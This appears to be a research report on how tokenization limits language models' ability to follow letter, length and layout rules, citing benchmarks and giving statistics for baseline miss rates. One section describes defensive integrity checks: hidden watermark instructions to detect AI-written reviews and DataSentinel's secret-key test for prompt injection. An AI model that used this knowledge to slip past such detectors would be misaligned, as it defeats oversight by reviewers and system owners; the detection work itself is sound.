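# How tokenization limits the reliability of format-based constraints on language models

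## What a tokenizer does to text, and what a format rule asks for

A large language model is a program that extends text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding a piece. The pieces are tokens, usually whole words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model works on it and joins the model's tokens back into text afterwards. Users often set rules for the form of the output, such as writing in capitals, staying under a hundred words, or ending with a fixed phrase. Many of these rules concern characters and exact layout, which the model doesn't handle directly.

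### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer. Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 to compress files, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often.

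The smallest units in today's tokenizers are bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Computers commonly store text in UTF-8, a standard that encodes each character as one to four bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so a small English example can treat letters as bytes. Sennrich and colleagues include such an example in their code. Its corpus contains *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Each word ends with an end-of-word symbol, written here as an underscore.

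The program counts neighbours. The letters "e" and "s" stand side by side nine times, six times in *newest* and three in *widest*. Two other pairs, "s" with "t" and "t" with the end sign, also reach nine, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it counted first. It adds `es` to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces every "e" followed by "s" with it, and counts again. Ten rounds go like this:

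| Round | Pair merged | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` + `s` | 9 | `es` |
| 2 | `es` + `t` | 9 | `est` |
| 3 | `est` + `_` | 9 | `est_` |
| 4 | `l` + `o` | 7 | `lo` |
| 5 | `lo` + `w` | 7 | `low` |
| 6 | `n` + `e` | 6 | `ne` |
| 7 | `ne` + `w` | 6 | `new` |
| 8 | `new` + `est_` | 6 | `newest_` |
| 9 | `low` + `_` | 5 | `low_` |
| 10 | `w` + `i` | 3 | `wi` |

By now *low* and *newest* are single tokens, *widest* is `wi` `d` `est_`, and *lower*, the rarest word, is still in four pieces: `low` `e` `r` `_`. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from the bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word *lowest*, which is not in the corpus, becomes `low` `est_`. Small changes in spelling have large effects on the split. If a typist swaps two letters and writes *newset*, the result is five tokens instead of the single token `newest_`: `new` `s` `e` `t` `_`.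 Capitalizing the first letter also splits the word. "N" and "n" are different bytes, so the merges that built `new` no longer apply, and *Newest* becomes `N` `e` `w` `est_`.

A working vocabulary comes from running the same loop for far longer on far more text. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) start it on a paragraph about Unicode, whose 533 characters take up 608 bytes because some of them are emoji and ornamental letters. The most frequent pair, "e" followed by a space, occurs 20 times. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens, and GPT-5's has about 200,000. Strings enter the vocabulary because they are frequent in the corpus, regardless of grammar or spelling. For instance, " trumpet" is one token in OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of vocabularies, but "flugelhorn" is not (*The difference between tokens and words*, 2025).

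### From a sentence to a list of numbers

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a software library, tiktoken. One of the vocabularies in it, cl100k_base, dates from GPT-4, and it cuts a familiar sentence as follows (the bars mark the cuts):

`The| quick| brown| fox| jumped| over| the| lazy| dog|.`

The sentence's 45 characters become ten tokens, or 4.5 characters per token, slightly more than the average of about four that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives for English. Each space belongs to the token after it. The model receives only the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary: 791, 4062, 14198, 39935, 27096, 927, 279, 16053, 5679, 13. The word "the" appears twice, as 791 ("The") and 279 (" the"), and the numbers don't show that the two are related.

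The tokenizer splits rarer strings into pieces, as in the toy corpus. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into `t|ik|token| is| great|!`. A word's position also affects how it is tokenized. According to the online explainer *Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into `un|belie|vable` when the word stands alone, but treats the whole word as one token after a space, where it usually appears in a sentence. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* lists three different token IDs for "red", one for the word in mid-sentence, one for mid-sentence with a capital, and one for the start of a sentence, where no space precedes it.

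Karpathy and Turgutlu describe how the model uses each number to look up a row in a large table. The row holds a list of values adjusted during training, and the rest of the network works on those values without receiving the letters themselves. The sentence about the fox contains four "e"s, in *The*, *jumped*, *over* and *the*, but that count cannot be read from the ten numbers alone. Models do learn a good deal about spelling indirectly, from their training text. To produce text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and the tokenizer turns its number back into bytes.

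One string can correspond to many token sequences. The toy vocabulary keeps its intermediate tokens, so *newest* can be tokenized in thirteen ways. Three ways to tokenize `new` and four ways to tokenize `est_` give twelve combinations, and the thirteenth is the single token `newest_`. The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always returns `newest_`, which is the canonical tokenization of the string. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which a model could also represent as "prob" plus "able" if both pieces are in its vocabulary.

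Models normally train on canonical sequences, but they can generate other sequences too. A model may generate `new` and then `est_`, and a human reader will see no difference. But a program that later converts the finished text back into tokens (retokenization) will produce one token where the model generated two. Encoding text and then decoding it returns the same text, but decoding tokens and then encoding the result may not return the same tokens. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Shantanu Jain, 2026) illustrates the first case with a one-line test that encodes "hello world", decodes the result, and gets the same two words back.

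These cuts depend on the tokenizer, and developers change tokenizers. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these releases, ran one long prompt through Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and counted 5,039 tokens for the older model and 7,335 for the newer. He also cites an experiment by William Liu in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, gave identical counts on all 31 test texts. Those models probably share a tokenizer, though OpenAI had not confirmed it when Willison wrote. Because the tokenizer may change between models, a letter-based rule tested on one model needs retesting on the next.

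### Why models use pieces of words

Sennrich and colleagues compared ways of splitting a large body of German text into tokens. Whole words produced 100 million tokens, 1.75 million of them distinct, and a separate test text still contained 1,079 tokens missing from that vocabulary. Single characters left no unknown tokens and needed a vocabulary of only 3,000, but they lengthened the text to 550 million tokens. BPE also left no unknown tokens. It needed a vocabulary of 63,000 and produced 112 million tokens, only 12% more than whole words.

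Because the tokenizer starts from bytes, that last property holds for any script. Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has about 155,000 entries, more than the roughly 100,000 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, so some characters have no token of their own. The tokenizer represents these characters with tokens for their bytes, so a token can be smaller than a character as well as larger than a word.

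Length matters because a model can attend to only so many tokens at once, and the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones climbs steeply as the sequence grows. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token on web text with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. To find out where the advantage of subword models (models whose tokens are mostly pieces of words) comes from, they trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on raw bytes and imitated one feature of subword tokens at a time. Fitting about four times as much text into each training step clearly helped, and so did information about where the subwords begin and end. The second gain suggests that the cuts, though arbitrary, carry some information about how English divides into meaningful parts. Developers therefore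 have solid reasons to keep subword tokens, even though byte-level models work without them.

### Format constraints and their checkers

A format constraint is a rule about the surface form of an output: its letters, length, layout, or a required marker. A checker is a program that decides whether the finished text meets the constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early and influential benchmark that pairs constraints with checkers. It has 25 kinds of instruction and 541 prompts, and includes only instructions that a simple program can verify, which rules out ones like "Write with a funny tone".

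This report uses four constraints as examples. IFEval includes the closing marker, the capitals and the letter count. The sentence acrostic comes from *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Constraint | What a checker does | What its programmer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| End with a set marker | Compares the end of the text with the marker | Whether a stray line break after the marker is a miss |
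| Write in capitals | Looks for any lower-case letter | Whether web addresses and code are exempt |
| Use the letter "e" exactly ten times | Counts | Whether "E" and "é" are also "e" |
| Begin successive sentences with given letters | Splits the text into sentences and collects the initials | Whether a sentence ends after "Dr." |

The decisions in the last column are harder than they look, because a checker can reject an output that any human reader would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks around it make a plain string comparison fail. They therefore added a looser checker, which tries every combination of removing the markup, the first line and the last line, and accepts the output if any version passes. This lets through some real misses, since a response that exceeds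 its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. For the same set of responses from the 2023 version of GPT-4, the share of prompts with every constraint met was 76.9 percent under the strict checker and 79.3 percent under the loose one.

The constraint is also different from the sentence that conveys it to the model. "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" set the same target, and the same checker works for both. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) presents a test suite that varies only the wording and holds the task, target, checker and model fixed. If results differ between two such phrasings, tokenization of the output is a poor explanation, because the required output is the same.

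### Shaping output, marking text, testing obedience

Most format constraints exist to make output usable. A form field may have room for only eight words, or another program may need JSON, a notation for structured data, and stop if a bracket is missing. In these cases, a failure matters only because it makes the output unusable, so someone runs the model again or repairs the text.

Other constraints mark text so that somebody can recognise it later. An in-context watermark is a detectable pattern that a prompt instructs a model to put into its text. The sentence acrostic can serve as one, because a person who knows the secret string of letters can check the sentences' initials while other readers notice nothing. The technique suits people who have no access to the model's internals. Conference organisers, for instance, can hide the instruction in a submitted paper, and if a reviewer gives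 the paper to a chatbot instead of reading it, the pattern may turn up in the review. The machine learning conference ICML used a method of this kind in 2026. Liu and colleagues report that it identified 795 reviews as AI-generated, about one percent of the total. A miss here means that a machine-written text goes unrecognised.

A format rule can also test whether a system still follows its owner's instructions. Some users of coding assistants do this informally by telling the assistant to address them by an absurd name. When the name disappears, they conclude that the assistant has stopped following their instruction file. *DataSentinel* (2025) applies a stricter version of this test to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that a model will process. The defender draws a random key, seven characters long in the experiments, and puts the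 instruction "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:" before the suspect text. If the key is missing from the model's output, the detector classifies the text as contaminated. This kind of test is an integrity check, which treats a broken format constraint as a sign that somebody has tampered with the model or its input.

In this last case, a missing key is treated as a sign of an attack, but a model can also drop a key, a name or a closing phrase without one. How reliably can a model that works in tokens follow a rule about letters, length or layout, and which of its failures does tokenization cause? When an output breaks such a rule, how much can the owner infer about whether someone has compromised the system?

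## Sorting constraints by what the model must know about letters

Token numbers don't encode spelling, so a model that has to start a sentence with "q" must have learned in training which words begin with that letter. Format constraints differ in how much spelling the model must know. Adding a closing marker requires almost none, while following a rule about the letter "e" requires knowing the spelling of every word in the output.

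### How a model learns spelling without seeing letters

A model can learn spellings from several features of ordinary text. Some text spells words out, as in "quick is spelled q-u-i-c-k". Single letters have their own tokens, so the tokens for the letters appear close to the token for the word. Typing errors also carry information about spelling. The toy tokenizer splits *newset* quite differently from *newest*, but both appear in the same kinds of sentences, so a model that relates the two will predict the next word better.

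A tokenizer can also split a correctly spelled word in several ways. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) show in *What do tokens know about their characters* that the GPT tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but produces `d|ictionary` without one, `d|iction|aries` for the plural without a space, and `d|icion|ary` for a misspelling. They estimate that a long word like this one, with its variants and misspellings, appears in more than 200 different tokenizations in a sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. A model could learn each equivalence separately, but knowing the spelling lets it connect them all, including tokenizations it has never seen.

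One experiment tested the idea by training simple word-vector models on text in which a share of the words had been split at random. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal values, was then trained to detect whether a token contains a given letter. With 5 percent of words split this way, the probe's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0, where guessing gives about 50. With half the words split, it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in a small corpus. The effect is small, and it may not be the same size in a large model.

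Early measurements focused on the embedding, the row of values a model looks up for each token. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell a token from its embedding alone. The probe exactly spelled 32.9 percent of the GPT-2 tokens it had not seen, and none when they replaced the embeddings with random values. Its score fell to 16.5 percent when they removed close relatives of the test tokens from its training data, since a probe that has seen *dog* can easily spell *dogs*. Kaushal and Mahowald reported a much higher score, 93.7, on the easier task of detecting whether a GPT-J token contains a given letter. According to Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, that score holds only for the letter "z". They measured 88 percent over the whole alphabet, and 84 percent after matching the tokens with and without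 the letter for length.

Sato and Sasano also trained small models on altered text to separate the cues. In one version, they replaced every letter at random, which destroyed English spelling. With whole words as tokens, the probe then did no better than chance. With BPE tokens it still reached 58.2 percent, because the merges carry some information about letters. In the toy vocabulary, for example, `lo` can never come directly before `w`, because the tokenizer would have merged them into `low`.

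English spelling is a stronger cue. When Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became `ent|erp|ris|e`, the probe could only guess at the letters of blocks that began a word. It reached 80.3 percent on later blocks, where the preceding letters limit what can follow. Grammatical endings such as "-ly" and "-ed" also help. Removing them from the training text lowered the probe's score by three to four points.

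Some facts about a word's letters are therefore available whenever the word appears, and others are not. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed words in a sentence unrelated to spelling and applied probes to the words' own tokens. In all 16 models, the probes recovered the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than a baseline built from simpler properties of the word. The probes could recover a word's length only at the end of a prompt that asked for it, just before the answer. A model apparently represents a word's first letter whenever the word appears, but computes its length only when a task requires it. The probes show what information is present, but a model may fail to use it.

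### CharBench: counting letters and finding them

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested what models can do with this knowledge. They drew 175,000 strings from a corpus of web and other text, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 10 characters, and wrote four kinds of question about them, all with answers that a simple program can check. They tested seven models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

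| Task | Example | Answer | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | "s" in *mississippi* | 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | *balloon* | 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | "e" in *cheese* | 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | "n" in *cinnamon* | 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The prompt limited the models' answers to a number, so they could not first write the word out letter by letter, as a person would in a hard case and as many current models do. CharBench therefore measures what a model can do with letters in a single step, which is also how a model works when it writes a constrained text without drafting.

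The 77 percent for counting probably overstates the models' ability. A string of ten characters or fewer seldom contains a letter more than twice, so a low guess is often right, whereas a position can take up to ten values. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by testing twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts in which the right count was one, two or three equally often. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent that guessing gives, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, scored 72 percent on CharBench's counting task and made its errors mainly where the true count was high, as expected if it favoured low answers.

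Uzan and Pinter then measured how properties of a string correlate with correct answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For letter counting, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average) and a weak one with the average number of characters per token (−0.14). It correlated more strongly with the string's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). If tokenization were the main obstacle to counting, the properties of the tokens should predict errors better than they do.

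The result was different for letter positions, where the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions. The averages over all seven models were weaker, at −0.23 and −0.15. Long tokens occur only in long strings, so part of this effect may come from string length, but string length alone correlated less strongly with GPT-4o's errors (−0.14 and −0.18). Token length probably matters because, to find a letter's position inside a long token, the model must know the order of all the letters before it, and none of them has its own token.

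### Newer models and practical tasks

All of CharBench's models date from 2024 or earlier. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. Several almost always correctly identified whether a word contained a given letter. When asked for the length of a string after four worked examples, the three sizes of Qwen3.5, from smallest to largest, were right 69.8, 88.0 and 95.8 percent of the time. These tasks are close to solved for short strings, even in models that run on a single good computer.

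The models that Larni and colleagues tested rarely located character positions correctly in long texts. Each model received documents of 200 to 500 words and had to return the text between two character positions. With four examples, GPT-OSS-20B returned the right text in 6.75 percent of cases, and no other model exceeded 0.5 percent. Because the task requires counting thousands of characters, failure is weak evidence of how well a model can find a letter inside one word, which SyntaxBench does not test. The study included none of the largest commercial models, so it does not show how they would perform.

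Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, did include some commercial models, and chose tasks with a practical use. Their ten tasks include ciphers, DNA sequences, text with swapped-in characters, the masking of card numbers, aligned tables, and maps and game boards drawn in characters. They kept the reasoning simple in each task, so that a failure would more likely come from the handling of characters. The following four results concern exact characters or layout:

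| Task | What the model must do | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke decoding | Rebuild a text from a log of typed keys and deletions | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Masking | Replace the right digits of phone, card and ID numbers with asterisks | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gomoku diagonals | Find five stones in a diagonal line on a board | 30% | 81% | 94% |
| Aligned tables | Pad the cells so that the column borders line up | 41% | 24% | 36% |

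DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Hou and colleagues found that it split words and rows into single characters in these steps. Once each character has its own token, the model no longer has to recall which characters a longer token contains. This method uses many more tokens. For masking, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 3,216 tokens, compared with 241 for DeepSeek-V3. Its success also depends on how much reasoning the user allows. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 97 percent of the Gomoku diagonals at its high setting and 42 percent at its low one.

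Small models still did poorly with extra reasoning steps. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored at or near zero on many tasks, despite writing thousands of tokens. On the DNA and protein sequences, its results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then got worse.

Aligning tables is the one task that the large models do poorly, and it is also the closest to a typical layout rule. To line up a border, a model must work out the length of each cell's text and add the right number of spaces in every row as it writes. GPT-5 masked digits almost perfectly but aligned tables in only about a third of cases. The best large model at this task, o4-mini at its high setting, aligned 59 percent.

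### Is tokenization the main cause?

Researchers disagree about how much tokenization is to blame for these failures. Some argue that models fail at letter-based tasks because tokenization hides the letters. Others argue that models have the letters available internally but fail later, when they have to count or locate them. The answer depends on how models perform when they do get the letters.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran an experiment close to this. They fed models ordinary text cut into single characters, which is far from the canonical tokenization the models were trained on. Across 20 benchmarks, the three models kept most of their normal performance: 90.8 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 79.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 62.0 percent for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct.

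All three were instruction-tuned: developers had trained them further on requests paired with responses. Models without this training replied to the same input in garbled text full of doubled letters. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to the separation of request and response. Both kinds of model could recognise a word cut into unusual pieces, but could not tell it from a misspelled one. A model that merely continues text imitates the apparent misspelling, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

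Single-character input also improved Llama's accuracy on letter tasks. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent when the model counted the most frequent letter in a word, and from 49.7 to 57.4 percent when it had to find five words whose initials spelled a given string. Hiding letters inside tokens evidently does some harm, but it cannot account for all the errors, because the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the words when it received each letter separately. The experiment is limited because Llama was not trained on single-character input from the start, and a model that was might count letters better.

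Larni and colleagues put more weight on tokenization. They compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers split random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so more of the letters are visible to the model. A model that relied on familiarity should do better on English. Only 25 of their 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

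Larni and colleagues' other evidence of trouble with tokens is weaker. Without reasoning, models gave the right length for 97.7 percent of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2 percent of those with six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, and CharBench found that longer words are harder anyway. If the only problem were that tokens hide letters, single-token words should be the hardest, but they were the easiest, possibly because models had learned the lengths of common words.

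The case against tokenization as the cause of letter-counting errors rests largely on work by Datta and colleagues. Their probes recovered letter counts from the early and middle layers of models whose answers were barely better than guesses. They then copied internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts changed the answer, and found that some components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count. They conclude that models often represent the correct count internally but fail to output it.

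Acharya and colleagues caution that a probe can score well on counts without reading any count. For example, it can pick up word length, since a long word is likely to contain more "e"s than a short one. In their own tests, probes for counts did not beat a baseline that used only such shortcuts until they chose words for which the shortcuts did not help predict the count. Datta and colleagues kept their training and test words apart but ran no control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. The late suppression of correct answers is still a plausible explanation for part of the problem in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but the evidence does not establish that the models fully worked out the count in every case.

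The evidence suggests that tokenization explains some letter-level failures but not others. It forces the model to recall letters that a person would read, which causes the clearest problems when a task depends on the exact order of letters inside a long token. Counting letters, however, remains difficult even when every letter is visible. Training can also make a difference. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains from building spelling into the embeddings, although Itzhak and Levy had found almost none. A single wrong letter count is therefore poor evidence that the tokenizer was at fault.

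### A sorting procedure

These results suggest a way to judge a format constraint before testing it, by answering the following questions in order. The constraint belongs at the last question that gets a "yes".

1. Can the model satisfy it by producing particular whole tokens?
2. Does it need the first letter of a word?
3. Does it need the number of times a letter occurs in a word?
4. Does it need the position of a letter within a word?
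5. Does it need a running total of letters or characters over the output?

The constraints are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Models represent a word's first letter along with the word, the models tested in CharBench counted letters better than they located them, and the newer models in SyntaxBench almost always failed when they had to find a position by counting through a whole document. A constraint is easier to meet if the model can reason and spell out the words before it writes the final text.

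Most of this evidence comes from questions about a given word, whereas a format constraint applies to text that the model writes itself. Writing is easier because the model can choose words with simple spelling, but harder because the text must also make sense. The placements below indicate only what kind of trouble to expect, not how often models satisfy whole constraints, which is a separate measurement.

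| Constraint | Place in the procedure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End with a set marker | Whole tokens | Inferred |
| Write in capitals | Whole tokens, plus spelling for rare words | Inferred |
| Begin successive sentences with given letters | First letter | Measured for single words, inferred for sentences |
| Use the letter "e" exactly ten times | Running total | Measured for single words, inferred for the total |

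A closing marker is already in the prompt, so the model can copy its tokens without knowing how they are spelled, even if the marker is a random key that the tokenizer splits into several odd pieces. If the marker is missing from the output, the model more likely lost track of the instruction or reached a length limit than had trouble with spelling.

Writing in capitals affects every letter but requires no counting or tracking of positions. A common word in capitals may have its own token, and headings and notices give a model many examples to learn from. Rarer words are harder because the tokenizer tends to split them into short pieces when they are in capitals, as with *Newest* in the toy vocabulary, and the model has to put those pieces in the right order. This suggests that errors would appear in names and technical terms before ordinary words, but none of the studies above tested this.

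A sentence acrostic constrains only the first token of each sentence, which must begin with the right letter. The closest measurement comes from the task in which Llama had to find five words for five given initials. It succeeded 49.7 percent of the time, or about 87 percent per letter if the letters were independent of one another. The letters were random, so they included awkward ones like "x" and "q", and the model was a small one from 2024. Unlike this task, a longer text also requires the model to remember, after each full sentence, which letter comes next. A failure there would be a failure of planning or memory, not tokenization.

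The rule about ten "e"s is the most demanding of the four. The model must get the number of "e"s in each word right, add them up as it writes, and stop at ten. Vowels were also the hardest letters to detect in Kaushal and Mahowald's probe. GPT-4o counted a letter correctly in 89.5 percent of CharBench's strings. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would get every word of a ten-word sentence right only about a third of the time. Common words are probably easier than CharBench's strings, and two errors may cancel out, so the real figure could be higher. But the calculation also assumes that the model always adds correctly, and the results for aligned tables and long documents suggest that it often doesn't. A reasoning model can avoid much of the difficulty by drafting a short sentence, spelling it out and counting before it answers.

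None of the four constraints requires the model to know where a letter falls within a word. A rule that did, such as requiring "r" as the third letter of every paragraph, would be a poor choice for a model that has to write without drafting. Finding a letter's position was the task on which CharBench's models did worst, and long tokens make it harder. A different tokenizer could also change which words cause trouble.

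## Measuring how often an uncompromised model breaks the rule

The sorting procedure doesn't measure how often an uncompromised model breaks a given format constraint. Finding this baseline miss rate requires running the model many times and counting the failures. Anyone who plans to treat a miss as a warning needs this rate first, because a rule that an uncompromised model breaks one time in five will raise frequent false alarms.

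### What to hold fixed

The rate depends on the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the wording of the rule, the tasks and the checker, so whoever measures it should keep all of these fixed. A name like "mistral-small-latest" is not an exact version, because the provider can point it at a new model at any time. The tasks should resemble the system's real work, and their text should come from a source the owner trusts, so that nobody has planted instructions in it.

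Sampling settings alone can determine the result. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the open model Qwen3.5 9B reasoned before answering and always took the most probable next token. It fell into loops and never reached an answer on 907 of 1,245 tasks. With the settings its developer recommends, it reached the output limit on only 2.1 percent of them.

The software around the model can fail too. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* reports that two Gemini models returned about three words whether the prompt asked for five or twelve. The study left both models out of its main comparisons because its own code may have saved only part of each reply. Reading a few dozen failed outputs will usually expose this kind of fault.

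Checkers need the same inspection. One rule in IFBench, a benchmark discussed below, asks for a certain number of different people's names. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), the checker counts only names on a fixed list, so a reply with the right number of names fails the check if those names aren't listed.

It also helps to run the same tasks without the rule to see how often outputs meet it by accident. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on a version of the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word while avoiding a list of related ones. When the models didn't know which words were forbidden, between 24.7 and 34.0 percent of their descriptions still passed. A pass rate of 35 percent on this task would therefore be almost no evidence that a model was following the rule.

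### From a count to an interval

Suppose an owner asks for a closing marker on 200 different tasks, and four outputs lack it. The observed miss rate is 2 percent, but another 200 tasks would probably give a slightly different count. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the method works, about 95 of every 100 such ranges contain the true rate.

The textbook range is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for n outputs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it runs from 0.1 to 3.9 percent. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable when misses are rare. If the owner had seen no misses, the range would run from zero to zero, even though 200 outputs can't prove that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals contain the true rate too rarely in small samples,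 and recommends the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favors Wilson for pass/fail results, after comparing methods on simulated and real evaluation data.

The Wilson interval has a centre and a half-width, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

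For four misses in 200, z²/n is 0.0192. The centre is 0.0296 / 1.0192 = 0.0290, and the half-width is 1.923 × 0.01105 = 0.0212. The interval runs from 0.8 to 5.0 percent, so the true miss rate could be more than twice the observed 2 percent. With no misses in 200, the interval runs from 0 to 1.9 percent. An owner who wants to show that the rate is below 1 percent needs about 380 outputs with no misses.

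All this assumes that the outputs are independent. They are not if the owner runs the same few prompts repeatedly, because some tasks are harder than others. Of 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed, all 14 models failed on 421 and succeeded on 46. A standard correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If the 200 outputs came from 20 prompts, ten each, and ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to only 54 independent outputs. Zero misses would then be consistent with a true rate of up to 6.6 percent. The same number of outputs therefore gives more information if they come from new prompts rather than repeats.

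### One, two or three constraints at a time

To measure format compliance on a large scale, Xu and colleagues wrote one to three format constraints into conversations of four to ten user turns and checked whether the final reply still met all of them. A second set of tasks had semantic instructions, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide, and language models graded most of those. To make sure the tasks were possible, the researchers kept only those for which GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had satisfied every requirement in at least one of eight tries.

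The 14 models met 37.5 percent of the individual format constraints on average, against 90.6 percent of the semantic instructions. The comparison is a little unfair because the semantic instructions are everyday user requests, whereas the format constraints come from IFBench, whose designers looked for ones that models found hard. Most of the open models also ran without reasoning. Still, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14, missed 38 percent of the format constraints without any tampering.

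The share of tasks on which a model met every constraint fell quickly as the number of constraints rose:

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Adding constraints did not make each one harder to meet. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33 and 40 percent, so models failed more tasks because they had more chances to miss. If misses were independent, a model that meets a fraction q of constraints would pass a task with k of them about qᵏ of the time. Every model did better than that, by 3 percentage points on average with two constraints and 6 with three, because misses tend to occur in the same difficult tasks. An owner who attaches several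 format rules to a system should therefore measure how often a clean model breaks at least one of them, rather than estimate this by multiplying the separate pass rates.

Forgetting does not seem to explain these misses. Models followed constraints given in the opening turn as often as those given just before the final reply, and compliance did not fall as conversations lengthened from four to ten turns. Xu and colleagues point out that another benchmark, SEQUOR, did show a decline over 50 turns.

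Reasoning raised the task pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, and GPT-OSS 120B went from 12.7 percent at its low reasoning setting to 23.1 percent at its high one. The Qwen3.5 models wrote about 700 tokens per reply without reasoning and more than 5,000 with it. These gains don't show what caused the original misses, since a model can use the extra tokens to plan its sentences, count, or spell out words.

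A near miss can count the same as ignoring the rule. One rule required the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a poem in which one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", and the checker rejected it.

### Letter rules, word rules and layout rules

IFBench, the source of those constraints, comes from Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They designed it as a harder successor to IFEval, on which many models had come to score above 80 percent. It has 58 constraints and 300 prompts. Its list can be sorted roughly by what a model must know:

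| The rule concerns | Examples from IFBench |
|---|---|
| Letters inside words | Use only words whose lengths are prime numbers; use only one type of vowel; include ten palindromes |
| First letters | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet; never start two neighbouring words with the same letter |
| Whole words | Put a keyword at a set place in a set sentence; use no word more than N times |
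| Layout | End every sentence with an emoji; put each word on its own line; nest brackets five deep |

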